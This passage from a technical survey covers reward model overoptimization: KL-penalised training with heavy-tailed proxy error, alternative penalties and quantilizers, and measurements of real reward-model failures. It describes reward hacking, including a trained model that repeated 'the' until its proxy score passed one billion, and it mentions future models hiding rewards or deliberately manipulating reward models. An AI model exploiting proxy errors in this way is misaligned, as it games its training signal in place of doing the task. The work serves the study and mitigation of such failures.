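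A real model has a maximum text length, which limits what the corollary means for practice. The model can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues accept this and treat a score as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

The corollary also proves only that such models exist. At any fixed β the objective has no maximum, so neither these models nor any others are optimal. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that score and KL divergence both grow, in which case true value could grow too. In the second row of the table, one in a billion of the base model's answers scores above 1,000. A training run that sampled ten million answers would have about a 1% chance of including one.

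*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online essay that presents the same theorems, warns that someone who saw only the trained model's answers would find it hard to tell that model from the base model. The essay originally said "impossible". A commenter objected that the model would have to sample the extreme answers during training to learn them, and that developers could easily spot such outliers. The reply accepted the criticism but said that future training methods might generalise to situations the model never met in training, or might hide the rewards from human view.

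Training can find extreme scores when a gradual path leads to them. Kwa and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on a proxy score. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and created the proxy by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the answer contained the word "the". The training software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it repeated the word many times, and the proxy score passed one billion. The evidence that quality fell is two sample answers. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

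### When the error has a finite maximum

Capping the error at some large value restores an optimum, and the difference between a fixed β and a fixed KL budget then becomes extreme. Let V be a standard Gaussian and let the error have P(X > x) = 1/x³ as before, but capped at 1,000.

At β = 1 the weight factorises into a term for true value and a term for error, so average true value rises by one standard deviation, as it would without any error. Almost every answer has the maximum error, and the KL divergence is about 21 nats, of which only 0.5 comes from the shift in true value.

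With a KL limit of 3.6 nats, the best policy requires a β of about 52. The average error rises to about 200, but average true value rises by only 0.02, compared with 1.90 under Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all of the allowed KL divergence goes toward making large errors more likely, because they raise the score so much for so little divergence. Under the same limit, raising the maximum error B shrinks the gain in true value roughly in proportion to (ln B)/B. If β were fixed instead, raising B would increase the KL divergence but leave the gain unchanged.

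This matters because developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues expect true value to end up near the base level in that case, based on an informal argument. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once the average score is very high, lowering quality reduces the score less than exploiting errors less often does. The calculation above gives the same result for an error that has a high maximum. If the error has no maximum, a fixed KL limit doesn't determine true value, because a model could use almost all of the allowed divergence to raise true value and still get an unlimited score from the remainder.

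*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for KL-regularised learning with an imperfect reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

### Clipping the score

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge because it limits how far a model can follow a faulty proxy but does not repair the proxy. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training runs dropped the penalty, including one that improved reasoning with rule-based rewards. A developer who keeps some form of penalty can change the score, the penalty, or both.

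Clipping every score at a maximum guarantees that an optimum exists, but it can raise true value much less than a natural maximum on the error would. In the example above, answers with the maximum error of 1,000 still differed in score according to their true value. If the developer instead clips the score itself at 1,000, those differences disappear. At β = 1, nearly all the probability then goes to answers that reached the cap because of their errors, and true value rises by about 0.003 instead of 1.

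The cap therefore has to be low enough for many ordinary answers to reach it, as with best-of-n. As β shrinks towards zero, exponential weighting on capped scores approaches the same quantilizer that best-of-n does.

Clipping does harm when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Clipping did less harm in reinforcement learning on Atari games, where researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

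Applying a bounded function to the average score, instead of to each score, does not help. If the developer maximises such a function minus a KL penalty, the construction in Theorem 1 gives a model that gets close to the maximum with a KL divergence near zero. Any model close enough to the optimum must therefore have almost no KL divergence, and so almost no gain in true value.

### Chi-squared penalties

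A different penalty can make the construction in Theorem 1 expensive. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = ½ E₀[(P/P₀ − 1)²].

This measure penalizes very large increases in probability far more than KL divergence does because it squares the density ratio P/P₀, the factor by which an option's probability changes. In the example with c = 10, it is about 50,000 at a threshold of 1,000 and about 50 million at a threshold of one million, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

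The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a general limit:

E_P[X] − E₀[X] ≤ σX·√(2χ²).

The bound holds for every error with finite variance, regardless of its tail or how it depends on true value. The average error can therefore rise only by a limited amount, so any gain in score beyond that amount must come from higher true value.

The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty gives an option the density ratio (U − τ)/β if its score U exceeds a threshold τ, and drops it otherwise, with τ set so that the probabilities sum to one. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) contrasts this linear reweighting with the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces. For scores with a range of R, Huang and colleagues show that the largest density ratio is of order 1 + R/β under their penalty, and can be of order exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 10 and β = 1, these expressions equal 11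 and about 22,000.

They are concerned more with scarce data than with heavy tails. A reward model learns from answers that the base model wrote, so its accuracy is known only for answers of that kind, and the chi-squared divergence measures how well that accuracy carries over to a new model's answers. Their training method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. χPO keeps a KL term alongside the chi-squared one because a pure chi-squared penalty can set probabilities to zero, which breaks the formula that lets the method do without a reward model.

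The guarantee for χPO assumes that true rewards are bounded and that the class of models under training contains the optimal one. Its error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the standard model of how people compare answers. They also say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data, and the best β depends on quantities the developer does not know. A default β gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies the same penalty when choosing among finished answers instead of during training.

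A chi-squared penalty limits the harm from a given amount of selection, but true value can still fall back to the base average if β is too small. In the ±1 example with Student-t error, the optimal policy's true value peaks at 0.71 when β is about 0.5, then falls to 0.62 at β = 0.13, 0.51 at β = 0.06 and 0.19 at β = 0.006. Weakening the penalty raises the threshold τ until only answers with extreme errors exceed it.

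### A family of penalties that ends in the quantilizer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of penalties that includes both KL and chi-squared. The Rényi divergence of order α is

ln E₀[(P/P₀)^α] / (α − 1).

It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, is a function of the chi-squared divergence at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows without limit. Under a limit on this divergence, the best policy weights each option in proportion to

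(U − t)^(1/(α − 1))

if its score exceeds a threshold t, and drops it otherwise. At α = 2 the weight is linear. As α grows, the exponent tends to zero and every option above the threshold gets the same weight, which is a quantilizer. A q-quantilizer is thus the rule that maximises the average score when no option may become more than 1/q times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget of any order α above 1 limits the gain in average score if the score's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This condition covers some heavy tails but not power laws such as Student-t or Pareto. For power laws with finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound still works at α = 2. Both bounds limit how far the proxy score can rise, but neither shows that true value rises with it.

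They also compared the penalties by training a small language model against a small reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for true value. Because the reward scores appeared light-tailed, they raised the scores' absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept their signs, which makes the tails heavy without changing the ranking. Under the KL penalty, the larger model's score rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from the base model. Under the penalties with α from 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They found the same contrast when they added heavy-tailed noise to the scores, and when they trained a model to find nonsense strings of tokens that a reward model overrates.

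The higher orders' stability may also come partly from milder selection. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout, and for any given model the Rényi divergence never falls as α rises, so the higher-order penalties were stricter.

Stricter penalties yield less true value when the error is light-tailed. Hsu and colleagues argue that too much caution in this case wastes the best candidates. The table shows the loss at equal KL divergence, with V and X as standard Gaussians, alongside each rule's best result in the ±1 example with Student-t error.

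| Rule | Largest density ratio | True value under Gaussian error, at 3.6 nats | Best true value under Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | No limit, grows exponentially with score | 1.90 | No optimum at any β |
| Best-of-n | n | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Chi-squared penalty | No limit, grows linearly with score | 1.76 | 0.71 |
| Quantilizer | 1/q | 1.63 | 0.76 |

Under Gaussian error, the chi-squared penalty gives up about 7% of the gain from the KL penalty, and the quantilizer gives up about 14%, but the quantilizer's cap rules out the construction in Theorem 1. That construction raises the share of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, while a 2.7% quantilizer can raise it to at most 37 in a billion. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests replacing the KL penalty with such a cap on the odds of each action, and says that the cap still gives positive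 true value under heavy-tailed error. This is right for independent error at moderate values of q, but the gain approaches zero as q does.

A cap on the density ratio is also harder to enforce in training than a KL penalty. A developer can estimate KL divergence by averaging over the model's sampled answers, but the answer with the largest density ratio may never appear in the sample. Quantilizing the finished base model's answers avoids this problem.

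## Measuring the error tail of a real proxy

To apply these results to a particular reward model, a developer needs to know how often it badly overrates an answer, and whether those answers tend to be good or bad. Plotting the upper tail of the scores is the easiest check, but scores can look light-tailed even when the errors are large. Scoring answers of known quality is a more direct test. So far, the clearest failures of real reward models come from errors that depend on true value, and nobody has shown that heavy tails are common.

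### Three ways to look at a tail

A *log-survival plot* shows, for each x, the logarithm of the share of values above x. An exponential tail gives a straight line. A lighter tail bends downwards, and a heavy tail flattens out.

| Distribution | ln P(X > 2) | ln P(X > 4) | ln P(X > 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | −3.8 | −10.4 | −20.7 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | −2.7 | −4.7 | −6.7 |
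| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | −2.7 | −4.3 | −5.4 |

Gui and colleagues show that the line's steepness far out in the tail approaches λ, the limit that determines whether average true value rises to its maximum, levels off or returns to the base average. Getting far enough into the tail is difficult. The Laplace and Student-t curves meet at 2 and are only 0.4 apart at 4. A plot of 1,000 values ends near ln(1/1,000), or −6.9, and its last few points each depend on one or two values.

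A *Q-Q plot* plots the sorted data against the values expected at the same ranks under a reference distribution. If the data follow the reference distribution, the points lie on a straight line. With a Gaussian reference, points that rise above the line show only that the tail is heavier than Gaussian, which is also true of a Laplace tail. A test for a heavy tail should instead use an exponential reference and check that the slope keeps increasing towards the right.

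The highest points on such a plot are unreliable. In a sample from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gap between the largest and second-largest values averages 1, whatever the sample size. The gap exceeds 3 in about one sample out of twenty, so a single outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

The *Hill estimator*, which dates from 1975, measures how fast a power-law tail falls. If P(X > x) falls as x^(−a), then among values above a high cut-off, the logarithm of a value's ratio to the cut-off averages 1/a. The estimator divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)-th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios to estimate 1/a.

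Suppose the six largest errors among 1,000 answers are 40, 20, 14, 11, 9 and 8. With k = 5, we divide the five largest by the sixth, which gives ratios of 5, 2.5, 1.75, 1.375 and 1.125. Their logarithms are 1.61, 0.92, 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12, which average 0.70. The estimated exponent a is 1/0.70, or about 1.4. The standard error of the average is roughly 0.70/√5, or 0.31, so exponents from 1.0 to 2.6 are within one standard error.

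Choosing k involves a trade-off. Hsu and colleagues note that a cut-off far out in the tail keeps bias low, because the power-law approximation is most accurate there, but leaves few values to average. Analysts therefore usually plot the estimate against k and look for a stretch where it levels off. The next table gives the values the estimator would approach with unlimited data.

| Values used | Gaussian | Log-normal | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
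|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The estimator returns a positive number even for a Gaussian, whose tail follows no power law. The Student-t column settles at 1/3, the correct value. The log-normal column keeps falling towards zero, like the Gaussian one, even though log-normal error is heavy-tailed and brings average true value back to the base average. So a Hill plot that never settles is evidence against a power law, but it does not show that the tail is light.

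The estimate also depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to all six errors in the example lowers the estimate from 0.70 to 0.41 and raises the exponent from 1.4 to 2.5. This matters for reward models because their scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues had to shift each model's scores to a common average before comparing them.

Stretching the scale can make a heavy tail appear where there was none. Hsu and colleagues work with scores r between 0 and 1, which cannot have a heavy tail, so they apply the estimator to 1/(1 − r). If the original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the transformed scores have a power-law tail with exponent 1. The estimate then describes how densely the original scores cluster near 1. Argmax and quantilization would choose the same options on either scale.

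Any real set of answers has a highest score, so "heavy-tailed" can only mean heavy over the range that selection reaches. For best-of-n, changing the calibration curve only in the top fraction δ of scores changes the yield by at most nδ times the range of true values. Changes in the top 0.1% of scores can therefore move the yield by at most a tenth of that range with 100 candidates, but can determine the outcome with 10,000.

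### Why the scores' tail is not the errors' tail

If error and true value are independent, a light-tailed score does imply a light-tailed error. Let m be the median of V. At least half of all options are worth m or more, and any of these scores above t if its error exceeds t − m. Therefore

P(U > t) ≥ ½ · P(X > t − m),

and the error's upper tail can be no heavier than the score's. The reverse does not hold, because a heavy-tailed score may owe its tail to V, as when a forecast of profits correctly identifies a few huge successes.

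If X and V are not independent, even the first inference fails. Suppose a language model occasionally writes a disastrous answer, and the reward model gives it an ordinary score. The error on that answer is enormous, because X = U − V and V is very low, but the scores don't reveal it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that U can be light-tailed when X and V are both heavy-tailed, though they do not expect this in practice. Even a light tail doesn't guarantee safety if scores vary more among bad answers than among good ones.

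If answers are labeled right or wrong, the error can be measured separately from V. All wrong answers to a question have the same V, so their scores differ only because of error. Gui and colleagues recommend drawing the log-survival plot for these answers alone. A second plot for the right answers would show whether the two groups have the same tail, which the pooled scores cannot show.

Selection compares answers to the same question, so each plot should use answers to only one question. Pooling questions whose scores have different spreads can produce a heavy tail that no single question has. But a plot for one question needs many answers, and Gui and colleagues did not attempt one on public data that had only 32 answers per question.

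### The 2024 measurements

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues published the best-known attempt to measure the tails of real reward models. They examined a small model built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

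| Reward model | Texts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Approximately Gaussian |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier than Gaussian, with an outlier on the exponential Q-Q plot |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 generated sequences | Approximately Gaussian, with a Hill estimate that never settled |

For Starling on random sequences, the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail. An estimate of 0.20 would normally imply a power law with exponent 5, but a Gaussian centred on zero also gives 0.20 when the estimator uses the top 4% or 5% of values. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the generated sequences, since no developer would use random tokens as a base distribution. A directed search for high-scoring texts also found none with scores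 high enough to produce catastrophic Goodhart.

These results describe the scores of two models that are now old, on texts that were not answers to real questions. Kwa and colleagues did not measure true value, so they could not observe the errors. The sample size also limits how rare an inflated score they could have found. If one generated text in 100,000 received a greatly inflated score, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none.

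### True reward fell under strong selection

Two years earlier, Gao and colleagues had run the experiment in which true value rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for true value. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They generated answers with a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and selected among them by the proxy's score.

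With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a simple formula fitted the average gain in gold score under best-of-n:

R = d(α − βd).

Here α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true value fell later and more gently. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the divergence. If a proxy gives its best results at n = 32 (2.5 nats), the gain should be gone at about 10 nats (n ≈ 60,000).

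Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data.

Under reinforcement learning, the formula that fit best was d(α − β ln d), which falls more slowly after its peak. The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

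Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. A larger language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Results on single questions are more erratic than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is itself a flawed proxy for what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study.

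### Competing explanations for the fall

Kwa and colleagues attribute this fall to dependence between error and true value. Answers with large errors may have features that the proxy rewards and the true objective penalises. Gao and colleagues give a version of this explanation, in which selection moved the answers outside the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

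Heavy-tailed error is the main rival explanation. Kwa and colleagues allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models. If OpenAI's models had them, the relevant result for best-of-n would be their Theorem 5, on selection above a threshold. They say Theorem 1 would explain the fall directly, but it cannot do so for best-of-n, which never makes an answer more than n times as likely. The construction in Theorem 1 needs far larger increases.

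The two explanations differ on where average true value ends up, because it can end below the base average only if the error depends on true value. Gao and colleagues' formulas fall below zero without limit, but this is extrapolated rather than observed. A light-tailed error that isn't log-concave is another possible explanation, since a small group of overrated answers can cause a temporary dip in average true value.

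Similar curves appear when developers train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to these runs, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length was not the whole cause.

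Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. With M comparisons, the highest gold score each proxy reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% as M rises from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(ln M)).

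Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit of this form for Gaussian true values. The proof relies on the limited information that M comparisons give about the best answers, and it assumes nothing about the error's tail. It explains why the peak is low when data are scarce, but not why true value falls after the peak. The proxy in their theory is the expected true value given the data, and selecting harder on it does not lower true value on average.

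### Real failures in 2026

Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, so they needed no gold model. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school-level problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without. Of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring method, only one showed a statistically supported fall in correctness as n increased.

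When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without seeing the question, correctness peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 5.97 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.16 to 8.78). When the same model also saw the question, the apparent peak came at n = 64 and the drop was 0.5 percentage points, well within sampling noise.

Hiding the question seems an obvious cause, but Gui and colleagues' control experiments point elsewhere.

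| What Tulu saw | Peak n | Drop by n = 256 | Correctness of top 1%, less overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 64 | 0.005, not supported | +0.054 |
| Answer only | 4 | 0.060, supported | −0.031 |
| "Question omitted" notice and answer | 96 | 0.008, not supported | +0.049 |
| Another problem's question and answer | 16 | 0.010, not supported | +0.023 |

In the failing case, the software presented the answer as if the user had written it. The failure disappeared when a notice replaced the question and the answer stayed in its usual place. The missing question therefore cannot be the only cause, and the change of format may have caused the failure. A bias toward long answers does not explain the failure either, because the top-scoring answers in the failing case were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked final answer.

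A broader survey used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per question from four language models. PPE covers five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. With thirteen reward models, this gave 65 pairs of reward model and task.

Their main statistic was the tail excess, which is a quantilizer's average true value minus the base average, with q set to one eighth. For each question, they took the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers, subtracted the share among all 32, and averaged the differences over questions. If 12 of 32 answers are correct but only one of the top four is, that question contributes 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. Unlike a plot of the scores' tail, this statistic requires labels for which answers are correct.

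The tail excess was negative for six of the 65 pairs, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Tail excess | Best n | Correctness lost from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

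Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise and fall. For the last four models in the table, selecting by score was worse from the start than picking at random, and quantilization would not have avoided the loss. With Starling, picking at random from the top four answers loses 0.157, almost as much as taking the top answer out of 32. Nemotron had this problem despite its 340 billion parameters.

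A small tail excess may be sampling noise. If scores carried no information and half the programs were correct, the tail excess over the task's 507 questions would have a standard error of about 0.011. Eurus's −0.014 is therefore not clearly different from zero, and it becomes +0.003 when Gui and colleagues use the top eight answers instead of the top four. The other five values stay negative with that change.

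These failures also bear on the dispute about heavy tails. If a proxy's error is independent of true value, the top of the ranking is never worse on average than the whole, whatever the shape of the error's tail. A clearly negative tail excess therefore rules out independence. The Starling result and the MATH-500 failure both show one, although the error could also be heavy-tailed in either case.

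Wrong programs near the top of the ranking looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. Gui and colleagues report these differences without claiming that they caused the high rankings.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of each of the other five models also changed sign depending on which language model wrote the programs. A measurement on one language model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the tail excess on another's. All four language models that wrote programs date from 2024, so the survey does not show how common such failures are with current models.

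The shape of the score distribution alone was a poor predictor of when limiting n would help. Gui and colleagues compared different measures on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tail excess reached 0.983 and ordinary rank accuracy 0.972, a difference too small to be meaningful. The spread of the scores' upper tail, which needs no labels, reached only 0.355, worse than guessing.

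### No sample certifies a larger pool

A developer who has labelled 256 answers per question can estimate the yield of best-of-n for any n up to 256. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can justify assuming that a yield still rising at that point will keep rising. For any observed curve, there is another calibration curve that gives almost the same yields up to the largest n tested, but whose yield returns to the base average as n grows.

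The proof changes the calibration curve only at the very top of the ranking. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the developer would not notice a difference of one percentage point. Changing the top 1 in 25,600 answers alters the yield at n = 256 by at most one percentage point, but best-of-100,000 picks one of those answers 98% of the time. A sample of 16,000 answers, as large as the one Kwa and colleagues generated, has a better than even chance of containing none of them.

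Predictions beyond the tested size therefore depend on an assumption about the curve's shape. Gao and colleagues made such an assumption when they extended their formula from 1,000 answers to 60,000, and it held in their setting. They caution against relying on it for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which their own models were not.

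## Choosing the selection strength from data

A developer who can label some answers as right or wrong can estimate the calibration curve Q and calculate what each rule would yield. If Q falls near the top, the developer should use a small n or a loose q. Taking an answer from the rank where Q peaks is even better on average. Several published rules weaken best-of-n without using labels, but the developer needs labels to choose each rule's setting well.

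### From labelled answers to a choice of rule

Suppose the developer has 200 questions with 20 answers each, and a score and a label for every answer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Rank the answers to each question by score.
2. Average the labels at each rank over all questions. If the averages are noisy, group neighbouring ranks. Ten groups of two ranks contain 400 answers each.
3. Check whether the averages fall near the top. To see how much they vary by chance, resample whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.
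4. Calculate the yield of each rule, pick the best setting, and test it on questions that played no part in the choice.

For the fourth step, Gui and colleagues give an exact formula for the yield of best-of-n. If each question has K labelled answers, the answer that the proxy ranks j-th from the bottom wins in a share C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n) of all possible pools of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The yield is the average of the labels, weighted by these shares. With K = 20 and n = 4, the top answer has a weight of 20%, the second 16.8% and the third 14%. The formula covers n only up to K, so 20 labels per question are too few to justify best-of-100.

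Here is an invented curve that rises and then falls.

| Score decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Best-of-n picks from decile k with probability (k/10)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/10)ⁿ. For n = 4, this gives the top decile a 34% chance and the ninth a 25% chance.

| Rule | Yield |
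|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.514 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.605 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.643 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.597 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.510 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.500 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0.500 |
| Quantilizer, top 20% | 0.650 |
| Quantilizer, top 30% | 0.687 |
| Quantilizer, top 50% | 0.668 |
| Always the ninth decile | 0.800 |

Best-of-n does best at n = 4, and by n = 32 it is slightly worse than a random pick. The best quantilizer samples from the top 30% of answers. A looser cutoff would add answers from the seventh decile, which are right 68% of the time, just below the average for the top 30%.

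With 400 answers per decile, the drop from 0.80 to 0.50 is about nine standard errors, so the developer can be confident it is real. The difference between the eighth and ninth deciles is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the developer might pick the wrong one, but would lose only 0.04 by doing so.

An average over all questions can hide differences between them. Gui and colleagues note that if easy and hard questions peak at different ranks, the averaged curve can have two peaks even though each group's curve has one. In that case, the developer can estimate a separate curve and choose a separate strength for each group.

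### Why a fixed percentile wins on average

Any rule that chooses by rank yields a weighted average of Q, so no such rule can exceed Q's maximum. A quantilizer averages over everything above its cut-off, including the part where Q has fallen. A chooser who knows Q should therefore always take an answer from the rank where Q is highest, which is the same as choosing the answer with the highest expected true value given its score.

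A developer with 100 fresh answers can only approximate this. The 15th-ranked answer is in the middle of the ninth decile on average, but it has a 7% chance of being in the top decile, where answers are much worse. It yields 0.775. The 17th-ranked answer yields 0.786 because it is less likely to be in the top decile. The top-ranked answer yields 0.500.

If Q is known, randomizing does not raise average true value, so any reason to randomize has to come from what the chooser does not know. A quantilizer keeps the top end because it aims to stay close to the base distribution when the chooser cannot tell where in the ranking the bad options are. The 30% quantilizer makes no answer more than 3.3 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Picking at random from the eighth and ninth deciles instead raises the yield from 0.687 to 0.780, but raises this limit to 5. Picking from the ninth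 decile alone raises the limit to 10.

The fixed percentile is also more sensitive to mistakes about the curve. Suppose the developer switches to a new language model, and the ninth decile's share of correct answers falls to 0.50 as well. Always choosing the ninth decile then yields 0.500, while the 30% quantilizer yields 0.587. A developer who expects errors to get rapidly worse towards the top may still be right to discard the highest scores, but should remeasure the curve whenever the language model or reward model changes.

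### A limit on n, tested on held-out questions

Choosing the setting with the best noisy estimate reintroduces the optimizer's curse, because the winner probably benefited from luck. Gui and colleagues avoid this by splitting the questions into two halves. If the tail excess is negative in the first half, they set n to whichever of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 did best there. Otherwise they keep n = 32. They measure the gain from this choice on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

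They tried this on the public collection with 32 answers per question, comparing it with best-of-32 and with *softened best-of-n*, which picks a candidate at random with weights that grow exponentially with the score. For this test they replaced scores with ranks and used the first half of the labels to set how fast the weights grow.

| Gain in share correct over best-of-32 | Limit on n | Softened best-of-n |
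|---|---|---|
| All 65 pairs of reward model and task | 0.0085 (95% interval 0.0019 to 0.0168) | 0.0068 (−0.0003 to 0.0156) |
| Six pairs with a negative tail excess | 0.0924 | 0.0916 |

Over all 65 pairs, the two methods differed by 0.0017 (interval −0.0003 to 0.0036), so the test does not show that the limit is better. Essentially all of the average gain came from the six failing pairs, all on the programming task (6 × 0.0924/65 = 0.0085). On the other 59 pairs, the limit changed almost nothing, while softening lost about 0.002 on average.

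On the six pairs, best-of-32 had lost an average of 0.093 relative to the best n for each pair, so the limit recovered nearly all of the loss. For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, the best n was 1, which means ignoring the reward model. The gains for these three and for Eurus remained significant after a correction for testing many pairs at once. The limit doesn't help a developer whose labelled sample shows a healthy curve, and if the curve is bad, replacing the reward model may be better.

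### What softer weights can achieve

Softened best-of-n and its relatives all give higher-ranked answers at least as much weight as lower-ranked ones. For a single known curve, no rule of this kind can beat the best quantilizer. Any such rule is a mixture of uniform distributions, each over the top fraction q of answers for some q. Each of these distributions is a quantilizer, so the rule's yield is an average of quantilizers' yields and cannot exceed the highest of them.

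The next table gives each rule's best result on the ten-decile curve, with scores replaced by quantiles u. For the linear and exponential weights, it assumes a very large pool.

| Rule | Relative weight at quantile u | Best setting | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Equal above the cut-off | q = 30% | 0.687 |
| Linear weights | u − t above a threshold t | t ≈ 0.49 | 0.662 |
| Best-of-n | u^(n−1) | n = 4 | 0.643 |
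| Best-of-Poisson | (μu + 1)·e^(μu) | μ ≈ 4 | 0.629 |
| Exponential weights | e^(u/β) | β ≈ 0.19 | 0.626 |

Exponential weights do worst here because they put the most weight on the very top candidates. The limit does not apply to a method that varies its strength from question to question, since different questions have different curves. The main advantage of the linear and exponential rules is that adding candidates at a fixed setting does not keep increasing the selection strength.

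### Exponential weights

Softened best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/β). When β is very large, the pick is almost uniformly random, and as β approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows at a fixed β, the rule approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty with the same β.

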